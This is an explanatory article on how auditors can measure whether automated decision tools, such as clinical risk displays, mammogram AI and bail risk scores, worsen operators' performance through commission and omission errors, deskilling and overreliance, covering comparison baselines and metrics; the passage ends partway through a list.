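# Detecting when automated decision tools degrade the performance of human operators

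## How a decision tool can make its operator worse

A decision tool is software that recommends, scores, flags or filters for a person, called the operator, who then makes the decision. Operators include radiologists, nurses, pilots, baggage screeners and caseworkers. A tool can raise an operator's average results and still leave that operator worse at catching the tool's errors, noticing what it leaves out, or working without it. An audit is a planned test of whether a tool changes operator performance, in which the auditors set the comparison and the pass mark before they see any results.

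People worried about these effects decades before current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how automating an industrial plant or a cockpit can make the job harder for the person left in charge. Aviation researchers later named some of the effects, and much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where software now marks suspicious areas on scans and scores patients for risk.

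### Four harms

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested a remote patient monitoring display with nurses. Suppose a nurse uses a similar display to watch a dozen hospital patients. For each patient, it shows vital signs, laboratory results and a bar with the software's estimate of the chance of an emergency. One man, two days out of surgery, is developing a serious infection, but his bar shows 8%.

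Suppose the nurse has already noticed that his heart rate is climbing. She sees the low estimate, decides that the climb is harmless and puts off her next check. Acting on a wrong recommendation in this way is called a commission error, and long experience does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than that of products in clinical use, so the drop shows that radiologists are susceptible but not how much accuracy they lose in an ordinary clinic.

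Or the nurse may never open the man's chart. The display has marked three other patients in red, so she works through those three and assumes the unmarked patients are fine. Missing something because the tool did not flag it is called an omission error. Sánchez reports a small eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers that isolated this effect. On cancers the software had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the software.

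A diligent nurse can fail too, if the decisive fact is not on her screen. The man became slightly confused during the night, and a colleague recorded this in a free-text note that the software does not process or display. Everything on the nurse's screen is consistent with recovery. Nurses typically notice changes in pallor or mental state early, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses on four wards score their worry about each patient from the start of the shift, and found that worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. They warned that models built on the objective data in the record may lack information that nurses have. In *Model blindness*, Parmar, Illingworth and Thomas (2021) gave that name to the loss of performance that follows when a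 tool's model filters out relevant information or presents irrelevant information.

The remaining harm is to the nurse's ability. One night the display goes down, and she has to judge a dozen patients from their charts and what she sees at the bedside. After three years of looking at the bar first, she does this more slowly and less accurately than she used to. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through use of the tool. A colleague who qualified last year and has always worked with the display may never have learned to do the job without it, which is called never-skilling. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call it "upskilling inhibition" and attribute it to trainees missing the difficult cases they would otherwise have learned from.

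### Which harms show with the tool on

Following wrong advice, missing what the tool did not flag and deciding from filtered information all happen while the tool is running. They lower aided performance, meaning how well operators decide with the tool available. Switching the tool off removes the wrong advice and the false all-clear, and gives the nurse reason to look at the notes again.

Lost or missing skill shows the opposite pattern. As long as the display works and its estimates are right, the deskilled nurse makes good decisions and nobody has reason to suspect a problem. The loss appears when she works without the tool, for example when it is down or when she moves to a hospital that does not have it. But an operator needs skill to recognise a wrong estimate, so deskilling can also show up with the tool on, as a failure to catch its errors. To an observer, that failure looks the same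 as too much trust in the tool, and only a test without the tool can distinguish the two.

### Attention

Commission and omission errors are events that an auditor can count, while automation bias and complacency are explanations for them. Automation bias means giving a tool's output more weight than the evidence warrants, and complacency means checking the tool's work less than its reliability warrants. Both depend on how much reliance is warranted, so an error alone doesn't establish either. If a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a nurse alone would be right in 85, a nurse who always defers to the tool will make five errors instead of fifteen. Those five errors are evidence of bias only if she had information in front of her that should have changed her mind.

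In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A nurse with a dozen patients, medication rounds and a ringing telephone is likely to skip a second look at charts that the software has already rated. Most of these checks would have found nothing, so she gets little feedback that she is skipping too many.

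The review found both effects in novices and experts alike. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. Later evidence in Sánchez is consistent with these findings but does not settle the question. In one randomised trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when the researchers planted errors in a language model's suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm. An auditor can at least infer that neither a training certificate nor twenty years of service removes the need to test an operator. Wrong advice from a person may do similar harm. In another experiment, physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether the experimenters attributed the same wrong advice to an AI system or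 to a human expert.

### Monitoring and lost practice

Bainbridge argued that watching a machine do a job is harder than doing it. Drawing on wartime and post-war studies of vigilance, she noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can alert the operator, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

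People who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of its current state. In the plants Bainbridge describes, manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture. An operator who has only been monitoring lacks it when they have to take over, usually after something has already gone wrong. Checking the computer's decisions also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

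An organisation installs software because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. Bainbridge's most far-reaching point was that this task is impossible when the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow in real time. That goes too far for many present-day tools. A radiologist can look at the spot that the software has marked and form her own opinion in seconds. Sánchez suggests that this may be why tools that mark findings have done better in trials than a language model that offers a finished diagnosis, which takes about as much reasoning to check as to produce. No trial has tested that explanation.

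Automation also removes practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it oscillating around the target. Bainbridge wrote that these physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also fades, because how quickly people recall something depends on how often they use it. They acquire working knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. She feared that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. The most reliable systems may therefore need the largest investment in training, because people rarely need to step in.

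*Ironies of Automation* argues briefly from examples in industrial plants and cockpits and reports no experiment, and evidence that its predictions about skill hold in medicine is still thin. Natali and colleagues included 22 papers in the systematic part of their review, all of them interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces. They conclude that systematic evidence is lacking on how, when and for whom deskilling occurs, and add that people can also learn from AI, for instance through tutoring systems that adapt to the learner. Sánchez found only one study that measured clinicians' unaided performance after routine use of a tool, a before-and-after comparison of colonoscopists in Poland.

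### Reading the numbers

To find out whether a tool does any of this, auditors have to score decisions as right or wrong against a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the right answer. In breast screening, nobody knows on the day which women have cancer, so the researchers who ran MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammogram reading, counted the cancers that screening found and those that surfaced before the next round. Sánchez reports that readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and that another 1.55 per 1,000 surfaced later.

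Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the decision-maker catches. Here it is 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%. Standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0 per 1,000 and missed 1.76 that surfaced later, for a sensitivity of about 74%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the decision-maker leaves alone. It was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 of every 1,000 healthy women had a false alarm. Neither figure is enough on its own, because a nurse who called the emergency team for every patient would have perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. Both also depend on the reference standard. These figures count a woman as healthy if the readers missed her slow-growing cancer and it caused no symptoms before the next round.

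Any such figure comes from a limited number of cases, and different cases would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the sensitivity of 80.5%, the interval was 76.4% to 84.2%. More cases make the interval narrower. At an interim point, with 80,033 women, the detection rate with AI support was 1.2 times that of standard reading, with an interval of 1.0 to 1.5. A ratio of 1.0 would mean no difference. With the full 105,934 women, the ratio was 1.29 and the interval was 1.09 to 1.51, which excludes 1.0. Likewise, a small audit that finds "no significant loss" may have an interval wide enough to include a serious loss.

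MASAI also randomly assigned each woman's images to AI-supported readers or standard readers. Groups formed this way differ, apart from luck, only in the thing under test. Without random assignment, other differences can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, followed 9,938 patients at one hospital. They found that patients exposed to a deterioration-warning programme had a 10.4 percentage point lower risk of escalation, defined as a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The result is encouraging, but the researchers did not assign patients at random and so reported an association.

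Studies also differ in what they count as a good outcome. Gallo and colleagues treated a transfer to intensive care as something to avoid. In a trial of CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' recorded concerns, monitored patients were roughly 25% more likely to go to intensive care, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center presents this as part of a success. Both readings can be right, because a transfer may be a timely rescue or the result of staff acting too late. An auditor cannot distinguish the two from a raw count of transfers, which is another reason to insist on a reference standard for the decision itself.

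### Why testing the software is not enough

Developers commonly test a tool by running it on stored cases and comparing its output with the reference standard. This measures the software's sensitivity and specificity, but no operator takes part, so the test cannot detect changes in what operators do.

Even a thorough test of a tool's software can leave open how the tool affects the people using it. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that across 38,455 hospitalisations the model flagged only 33% of sepsis cases, and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The hospitals should have had these poor figures earlier, but we can't tell from them what happened to the other 67% of cases. Clinicians may have caught most of them if they kept looking for sepsis themselves, but any who took the absence of an alert as an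 all-clear would have missed patients they used to catch.

A tool that performs well alone does not reliably improve its operator's performance. In a trial with 50 physicians and difficult written cases, the language model GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians with conventional resources scored 74%. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4, so the results are consistent with a small harm or a modest benefit, but not a large benefit.

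Tools often do help operators, as in MASAI, and an audit designed only to look for damage would miss this. In a hypothetical hospital, nurses working alone would catch 75 of 100 deteriorating patients. A tool flags 90 of the 100, and nurses using it catch 88 of those. They catch only four of the ten unflagged patients, where alone they would have caught seven. The tool has made the nurses worse at finding the patients it does not flag, but it has raised the total caught from 75 to 92. An auditor who reports only one of these results gives the hospital bad advice. Sánchez observes that researchers generally make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect a harm, so the shortage of strong evidence of harm is weak evidence of safety.

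## Choosing what to compare

In the hypothetical hospital, nurses working alone caught 75 of 100 deteriorating patients, and nurses with the tool caught 92. Suppose the hospital keeps the tool for three years and then asks an auditor whether it has made the nurses worse. The auditor finds that they still catch 92 with the tool, but only 68 with it switched off. Nurses at a sister hospital also started at 75, have worked without the tool ever since, and now catch 78. The software flags 90 by itself. If false alarms are equally common throughout, the auditor can give four different answers:

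- With the tool on, the nurses catch 24 more patients than with it off.
- Without the tool, they catch 10 fewer than nurses who spent the same three years practising unaided.
- Without the tool, they catch 7 fewer than they did three years ago.
- With the tool, they catch 2 more than the software flags by itself.

All of these comparisons are correct, so the hospital's question has no answer until the audit specifies a baseline for the nurses' performance. The right baseline depends on the decision. To plan for a night when the display fails, the hospital needs to know that its nurses will catch 68 patients instead of 92. To decide whether the nurses need regular practice without the tool, the hospital should compare their 68 with the sister hospital's 78.

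Published research is often vague about what to compare. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually relied on short-term measures of the task. For courts, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) separates three questions: how well a risk tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how it changes the judge's decisions.

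### Aided and unaided performance now

The availability effect is the difference between operators' current performance with the tool and without it, given the same history. In the example it is 24 patients per 100. Statisticians define such effects using potential outcomes, the results the same person would get under each condition. A nurse who has assessed a patient with the display on cannot assess him afresh with it off, so one of the two outcomes is always unknown. If the auditor decides at random when the tool is on, the difference in average performance between aided and unaided decisions is still a fair estimate of the effect.

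Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a working paper on AI tools that help people judge whether online claims are true, defines the effect this way. In simplified notation:

availability effect = average of [ Y(c, on) − Y(c, off) ]

Y is 1 if the operator decides correctly and 0 otherwise, c is the operator's past experience with the tool, and the average is over operators and cases. Since c is the same in both terms, they differ only in whether the operator has the tool. A result of 0.20 means that operators get 20 more cases right out of every 100 when they have the tool. Trattner calls this quantity Tool-Removal Cost but says that, despite the name, it measures what the tool currently contributes, not skill loss.

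If people are always tested with a tool first and without it second, the difference in their performance may partly reflect the order. In a study that Trattner describes, adults practised checking health claims, and those who had practised with AI then judged four more claims with the assistant, followed by four without it. In the group whose assistant gave its answer first, accuracy was 88.6% with the assistant and 69.2% without. Trattner does not attribute the 19.4-point gap to the assistant's availability, because the unaided claims always came last and the participants may have been tired or still influenced by the aided ones.

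Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided this problem in a real court. At first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the arrested person without a deposit. The researchers showed the judge a risk tool's recommendation in randomly selected hearings. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of hearings where the judge did not see it and 24.5% of hearings where the judge did. The tool therefore had some influence, but the judge's error rate did not change.

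The court had no complete reference standard, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment also let the researchers estimate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the tool, even though they could not calculate either rate.

This comparison still has a problem, because the judge made the unaided decisions after seeing the tool's recommendations in other hearings. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that switching a tool on and off between cases can give biased estimates when using the tool changes how operators work, for instance by making them trust it more or tire of its alerts. They note that an earlier analysis of the bail trial found no sign of such carry-over, though the test may have been too weak to detect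 it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure. An auditor can still use this design to learn how much the tool helps people who already work with it, but it is a poor guide to the effect of introducing the tool in a workplace that has never had it.

### Unaided performance after tool use and after practice

The transfer effect is the effect of past tool use on later unaided performance, relative to a stated alternative. In the same simplified notation:

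transfer effect = average of [ L(c) − L(k) ]

Trattner's Epistemic Transfer Effect compares scores (L) on a later test without the tool between operators who practiced with the tool (c) and operators who did an alternative (k), such as unaided practice. Both groups take the same test. It has to use new cases, because otherwise it may measure memory of old answers. It also has to come after a delay. Trattner gives 7 to 14 days as an example but warns that a one-week test cannot establish an effect that lasts for months.

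The phrase "without the tool" also needs a definition. A nurse whose display has failed may still have the electronic record and a colleague to ask, or she may have only paper charts. She could pass a test under one of these conditions and fail it under the other.

Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which the transfer effect depends on the comparison group. On the later test, people who practised with AI score 70%, those who practised without it also score 70%, and those who did no extra practice score 60%. The availability effect is 20 points. Compared with unaided practice, the transfer effect is 70 − 70 = 0, so practising with AI was as good as practising without it. Compared with no practice, it is 70 − 60 = 10 points, so practising with AI was better than not practising. An auditor who saw only the 20-point availability effect might have told the employer that the people who practised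 with AI had become dependent on it.

The example gives no starting scores, so a transfer effect of zero doesn't show whether the people who used AI got better or worse. If everyone began at 60%, both practice groups improved. If everyone began at 80%, all three groups got worse, and the people who used AI lost as much as those who practised without it.

Good performance with a tool also does not reliably predict good performance without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. As a group, they did substantially better in the last phase than in the first. But when the researchers used scores from the middle phase to predict scores in the last, the predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask for AI, so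 the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, a manager who used the middle-phase scores to judge unaided skill would have misjudged both groups.

Trattner proposes a protocol whose definitions are ordinary causal comparisons that an auditor can use today. Trattner says the labels and thresholds built on those definitions still need validation, so an auditor should not rely on them alone to decide whether a tool passes.

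### Why a large availability effect does not prove lost skill

A good tool can have a large availability effect on its first day, before anyone has had time to lose skill. If nurses who have never seen the display catch 68 patients without it and 92 with it, the availability effect is 24 even though they have lost no skill. The nurses in the example also have an effect of 24, but they have fallen behind their colleagues.

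Wang and Baiocchi's definitions make it possible to separate the two situations. Their global effect is the performance of operators who have always had the tool minus that of operators who have never had it, which is 92 − 78 = 14 in the example. Their skilling effect compares the same two groups on a case where neither has the tool, which gives 68 − 78 = −10. It follows that, for operators who have used the tool throughout:

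availability effect = global effect − skilling effect

24 = 14 − (−10)

The tool's overall benefit accounts for 14 of the 24 patients, and the nurses' weaker unaided performance accounts for the other 10. The auditor can only work out this split with a group that never used the tool. The availability effect grows as unaided performance gets worse, so a vendor could present that decline as evidence of how much the tool helps.

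The same framework can detect a change in how people use the tool. Suppose the sister hospital's nurses would catch 95 patients on their first day with it, compared with the 92 that experienced users catch. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference of −3 a habituation effect. It could mean that nurses check less once they are used to the display, even though the tool still does more good than harm.

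### The same operators before and after

An auditor needs an earlier measurement of the same operators' unaided performance to establish deskilling, because a negative transfer effect can also occur when tool users learn less than their unaided colleagues. For example, if both groups started at 60 and tool users now score 68 while unaided colleagues score 78, neither group has lost skill. The tool users' smaller gain may still matter, particularly for trainees.

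But a fall over time may have causes other than the tool. In the example, the nurses went from 75 to 68 while their colleagues at the sister hospital went from 75 to 78. Suppose instead that the sister hospital's score had also fallen, to 69, because both hospitals now admit patients who are harder to assess. The change in patients would then explain most of the seven-patient drop. Scores can also fall because the later test cases are harder than the earlier ones. As Trattner points out, the before-and-after comparison of Polish colonoscopists does not separate exposure to AI from other changes over the period.

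Many employers will think of an audit only after they have introduced the tool, when it is too late to measure how their staff performed before it. They can still estimate a transfer effect by comparing their staff with similar operators elsewhere. Without random assignment, though, the two groups may have differed from the start.

### Reading the two effects together

Trattner combines the availability and transfer effects in a matrix. Each effect can be meaningfully positive, meaningfully negative or too close to zero to matter, which gives nine possible combinations.

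| | Later unaided performance is worse than the comparison group's | Later unaided performance is equivalent | Later unaided performance is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool helps now | Help now, with a later penalty | Help "on loan" | Help now and a later gain |
| The tool makes no material difference now | Later penalty only | No material effect | Later gain only |
| The tool harms now | Harm now and a later penalty | Harm now only | Harm now, with a later gain |

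The people in Trattner's example fall in the "on loan" cell when compared with unaided practice and in the top right cell when compared with no practice, so a cell is meaningful only if the auditor also names the comparison group. A single score would be a bad idea because a tool in the top left cell might be acceptable in an office where it is always available but unacceptable in a cockpit where it sometimes fails.

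To place a result in the matrix, the auditor has to set an equivalence margin, the largest difference small enough to ignore, before seeing the data. With a margin of 5 points on sensitivity, the hospital accepts that nurses may miss up to 5 more of every 100 deteriorating patients. The people responsible for the patients have to decide whether that is tolerable, because it is not a statistical question.

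Under the usual rule, which Trattner adopts, two results are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the rule amounts to two tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% error rate. Suppose an audit with a 5-point margin estimates a loss of 2 points, with an interval from 8 points worse to 4 points better. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval includes losses larger than 5 points, so the result is unresolved. A larger audit might estimate the same loss with an interval from 3.5 to 0.5 points worse. That loss is statistically significant, but the results are still equivalent because the whole interval lies inside the margin.

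A hospital that accepted "no significant difference" as proof of safety would reward vendors for testing few operators, because a small audit is less likely to detect a real difference. Under the equivalence rule, a small audit usually fails because its confidence interval is too wide.

Some published studies are too imprecise to show whether the groups they compare differ. In Trattner's health-claims study, one group of AI users saw the assistant's answer first, and the other had to look at evidence and commit to a judgment before seeing it. About eight days later, without the assistant, the odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times as high in the evidence-first group (95% interval 0.62 to 1.00). The difference just missed statistical significance, and an equivalence test with a 5-point margin was also inconclusive. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary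 Care Consultations* compared physicians who had AI assistance with the AI alone and found no significant difference. The odds ratio was 1.24, but the interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the assisted physicians could have been considerably worse or considerably better than the AI.

### The tool on its own

Comparing an operator who has the tool with the tool alone shows whether the operator adds anything. The best-known evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results from experiments on people, AI systems and the two combined, whose findings Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) restate in *AutoAnalysis*. The meta-analysis measured differences in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 but scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone.

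The average combines two opposite results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, the combination did better than either alone (0.46) when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone (−0.54) when the AI was stronger. A likely reason is that people who are worse than a tool overall are often bad at telling when it is wrong, so they override some of its correct answers. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this pattern in baggage screening and face matching, and suggests that people underestimate good systems and want to contribute to the decision.

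Vaccaro and colleagues have since built an automated successor to their 2024 analysis, using AI agents to find papers and extract results. By late October 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People working with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The new analysis covers only generative AI, not simple predictive models or rule-based aids, so the 2024 analysis is a closer match for an alarm or a risk score.

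*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that these experiments make the human–AI combination look worse than it has to be. It reanalyses the 74 studies behind the 2024 result and finds that the typical one was a single session of about 30 trials, with no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten studies had conditions with such feedback. Those conditions averaged 0.12 and conditions without feedback averaged −0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so missing feedback is a plausible explanation that still needs a direct test. Auditors still have reason to be careful with one-off sessions, because operators who learn at work how their cases turned out may use the tool better than an audit suggests.

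Operators can score below a tool working alone and still do at least as well as they would without it. Suppose nurses catch 75 patients alone and 85 with a tool that catches 90 by itself. The tool has helped them catch 10 more patients, even though they catch 5 fewer than it does alone. The physicians with GPT-4 likewise scored below the model but not below their colleagues without it. An auditor would be wrong to report either shortfall as degraded operator performance.

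The tool does not always perform better than the operator. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the risk tool automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, with or without its advice, on two of the three outcomes they examined. It would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. Even where the tool is better on average, a hospital may want a nurse to decide, because she can notice a confused patient whose symptoms were never entered into the software. The auditor has to include such patients in the test to find out whether she does.

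### Which comparison reveals which harm

An overall availability effect can hide harms that occur while the tool is on. In the hypothetical hospital, the overall gain in the first year hid the nurses' poorer results on patients the tool did not flag. To find such a loss, the auditor has to separately score the cases where the tool is wrong or gives no alert, and has to identify the same kinds of cases in the unaided group. Wang and Baiocchi solve this by running the tool on the unaided cases and recording its recommendations without showing them to the operators.

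The table omits the tool-alone comparison because that comparison cannot reveal any of the four harms. Deskilling and never-skilling have separate rows because they must be measured from different starting points.

| Harm | Comparison that can reveal it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice (commission errors) | Aided against unaided now | Separate scores for cases where the tool's advice is wrong |
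| Missing what the tool did not flag (omission errors) | Aided against unaided now | Separate scores for true cases that the tool leaves unflagged |
| Deciding from filtered or irrelevant information (model blindness) | Aided against unaided now | Cases where the tool hides the decisive fact or adds a distraction, and unaided operators who can see the full information |
| Losing a skill (deskilling) | The same operators, unaided, before and after a period of tool use | Test cases of equal difficulty, and similar operators who worked without the tool over the same period |
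| Never acquiring a skill (never-skilling) | Trainees' later unaided performance after learning with the tool against after learning without it | Random assignment or closely matched groups, and new cases after a delay |

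## Measures of degraded performance

After choosing a comparison, an auditor has to decide what to count. In an invented example, there are 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, such as whether a patient needs urgent attention. The tool is right on 900 of them. The auditor randomly divides the operators into two groups. Both groups judge all 1,000 cases, but only one has the tool. The table shows how many cases an average operator in each group gets right.

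| | Tool right (900 cases) | Tool wrong (100 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided operators | 738 (82%) | 62 (62%) | 800 (80.0%) |
| Aided operators | 855 (95%) | 40 (40%) | 895 (89.5%) |
| Tool alone | 900 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 900 (90.0%) |

The availability effect is a gain of 9.5 percentage points, but accuracy falls by 22 points on the 100 cases where the tool is wrong. Aided operators also score half a point below the tool working alone, because they correct 40 of its errors but overrule it on 45 cases where it is right.

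Misleading predictions can make operators perform much worse than they would without a tool. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Morey and colleagues in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about ten past intensive-care patients. With the tool's most accurate predictions, participants separated emergencies from non-emergencies 53% to 67% better than without it. With its most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse. A 100% loss means the ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger loss means participants were more concerned about the stable patients than about those in danger. These figures come from the extremes of the test, so they show how badly the tool can mislead nurses but not how often it will.

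### How accurate the tool has to be

In the invented example, the tool adds 13 points of accuracy where it is right and takes away 22 where it is wrong. If p is the share of cases on which the tool is right, then

change in accuracy = 13p − 22(1 − p)

The change is zero when 35p = 22, so help and harm balance at a tool accuracy of 22/35, or about 63%. This tool is right 90% of the time, well above that level.

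The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that the tool tends to fail on unusual patients, for whom a mistake does ten times as much damage. The loss term becomes 220(1 − p), and the balance point rises to 220/233, or about 94%, which the tool does not reach. If an ordinary error does one unit of damage, unaided operators cause 162 units on the cases where the tool is right and 380 on the others, for a total of 542. Aided operators cause 45 and 600, for a total of 645. The tool therefore increases the damage by 19%, even though it raises accuracy by 9.5 points. The tool working alone would cause 1,000 units, so the operators, who seemed to add nothing when all errors counted equally, prevent more than a third of that damage.

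Both balance points assume that the operators' accuracy within each column stays fixed when the tool's accuracy changes, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Operators may check a tool more closely if they often see it fail, and less closely if it rarely does. A better version of the tool may also make different errors, which could be harder to spot. A hospital can therefore use the balance point to see how much room for error it has with the tool it tested, but should not use it to approve the next version without a new test.

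### Omission and commission errors

The 100 wrong answers are a mixture of missed patients and false alarms, and operators may handle the two differently. An auditor can measure each with its own rate:

omission error rate = unflagged true cases that the operator misses ÷ all unflagged true cases

commission error rate = wrong recommendations that the operator acts on ÷ all wrong recommendations to act

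Suppose the tool failed to flag a patient who needed help in 40 of the 100 cases, and flagged a patient who did not need it in the other 60. Aided operators miss 26 of the 40, an omission error rate of 65%, and treat 34 of the 60 as urgent, a commission error rate of 57%.

The tool did not cause all of these errors, because some of the patients were hard to judge. Unaided operators missed 12 of the same 40 patients (30%) and wrongly treated 26 of the same 60 as urgent (43%). The tool therefore added 35 percentage points to the first rate and 13 to the second. An auditor who reports only the aided rates will blame the tool for errors that operators make without it.

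The choice of denominator also affects how serious the errors appear. As shares of all 1,000 cases, the omission errors come to 2.6% and the commission errors to 3.4%, which makes both look small and the omission errors look like the lesser problem. These percentages would also fall if the vendor improved the tool, even if operators kept accepting its remaining errors just as often.

Using the proper denominators leaves few cases for estimating each error rate. If one operator misses 26 of 40 unflagged patients, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 50% to 78%. An audit with enough cases to measure overall accuracy may have far too few to measure either error rate.

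### Changing an answer and keeping one

So far the example compares two groups of operators. It doesn't show whether an aided operator who gave a wrong answer would have been right alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get at this by asking each person to answer first without advice, then showing the advice and letting the person revise the answer. They leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the tool. For the rest, they define two ratios:

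relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person changes to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person keeps against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose the aided operators in the example first answer without the tool, do exactly as well as the unaided group at that stage, and then change an answer only to agree with the tool. They start with 162 wrong answers on the cases where the tool is right and correct 117 of them, so their relative AI reliance is 72%. They start with 62 right answers on the cases where the tool is wrong and keep 40 of them, so their relative self-reliance is 65%. They abandon the other 22, about one in three, to agree with the tool.

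An auditor needs both ratios because a change to the tool can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples were more likely to accept correct advice than people who saw only which features had influenced the tool. But they were somewhere between 1 and 25 points less likely than people who saw no explanation to keep a correct answer when the tool's advice was wrong.

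Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The explanations highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with explanations and 29.6% without, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with explanations and 71.9% without, which was not a significant difference. Each person saw only 16 reviews, and the researchers chose them so that the AI was wrong on eight. People were right on their own a little over half the time, so each person's self-reliance ratio is based on about four reviews. That may be enough to compare groups of a hundred, but it is too few to judge an individual.

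A single combined score can hide degraded performance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses to advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the confidence interval for the difference included moderate changes in either direction. A vendor could truthfully advertise the overall gain, but it would not tell a hospital whether explanations help staff catch the tool's errors.

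Asking operators for an answer before they see the tool's recommendation changes the task. An operator who has committed to an answer may defend it more than she would in ordinary work, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. An auditor who wants to know how operators normally behave should therefore also test a group that sees the recommendation immediately.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

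*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows why it can be a mistake to tell operators to trust a tool less when its wrong advice has led them to give up right answers. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the tool. In the example, the operators' first answers differ from the advice in 224 cases, and they side with the tool in 139 of those, or 62%. Someone who always knew whether the first answer or the advice was right would side with the tool in 162, or 72%. By this measure the operators rely on the tool too little, even though they gave up 22 right answers because of wrong advice.

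Guo and colleagues then separate the cost of relying too much or too little from the cost of relying on the tool in the wrong cases. This takes three scores:

- A perfect chooser, who sides with whichever of the operator and the tool is right, gets 962 cases right. The other 38 are out of reach because both are wrong.
- A chooser who may side with the tool only 139 times, as the operators did, but who picks the best 139 occasions, gets 939 right.
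- The operators get 895 right.

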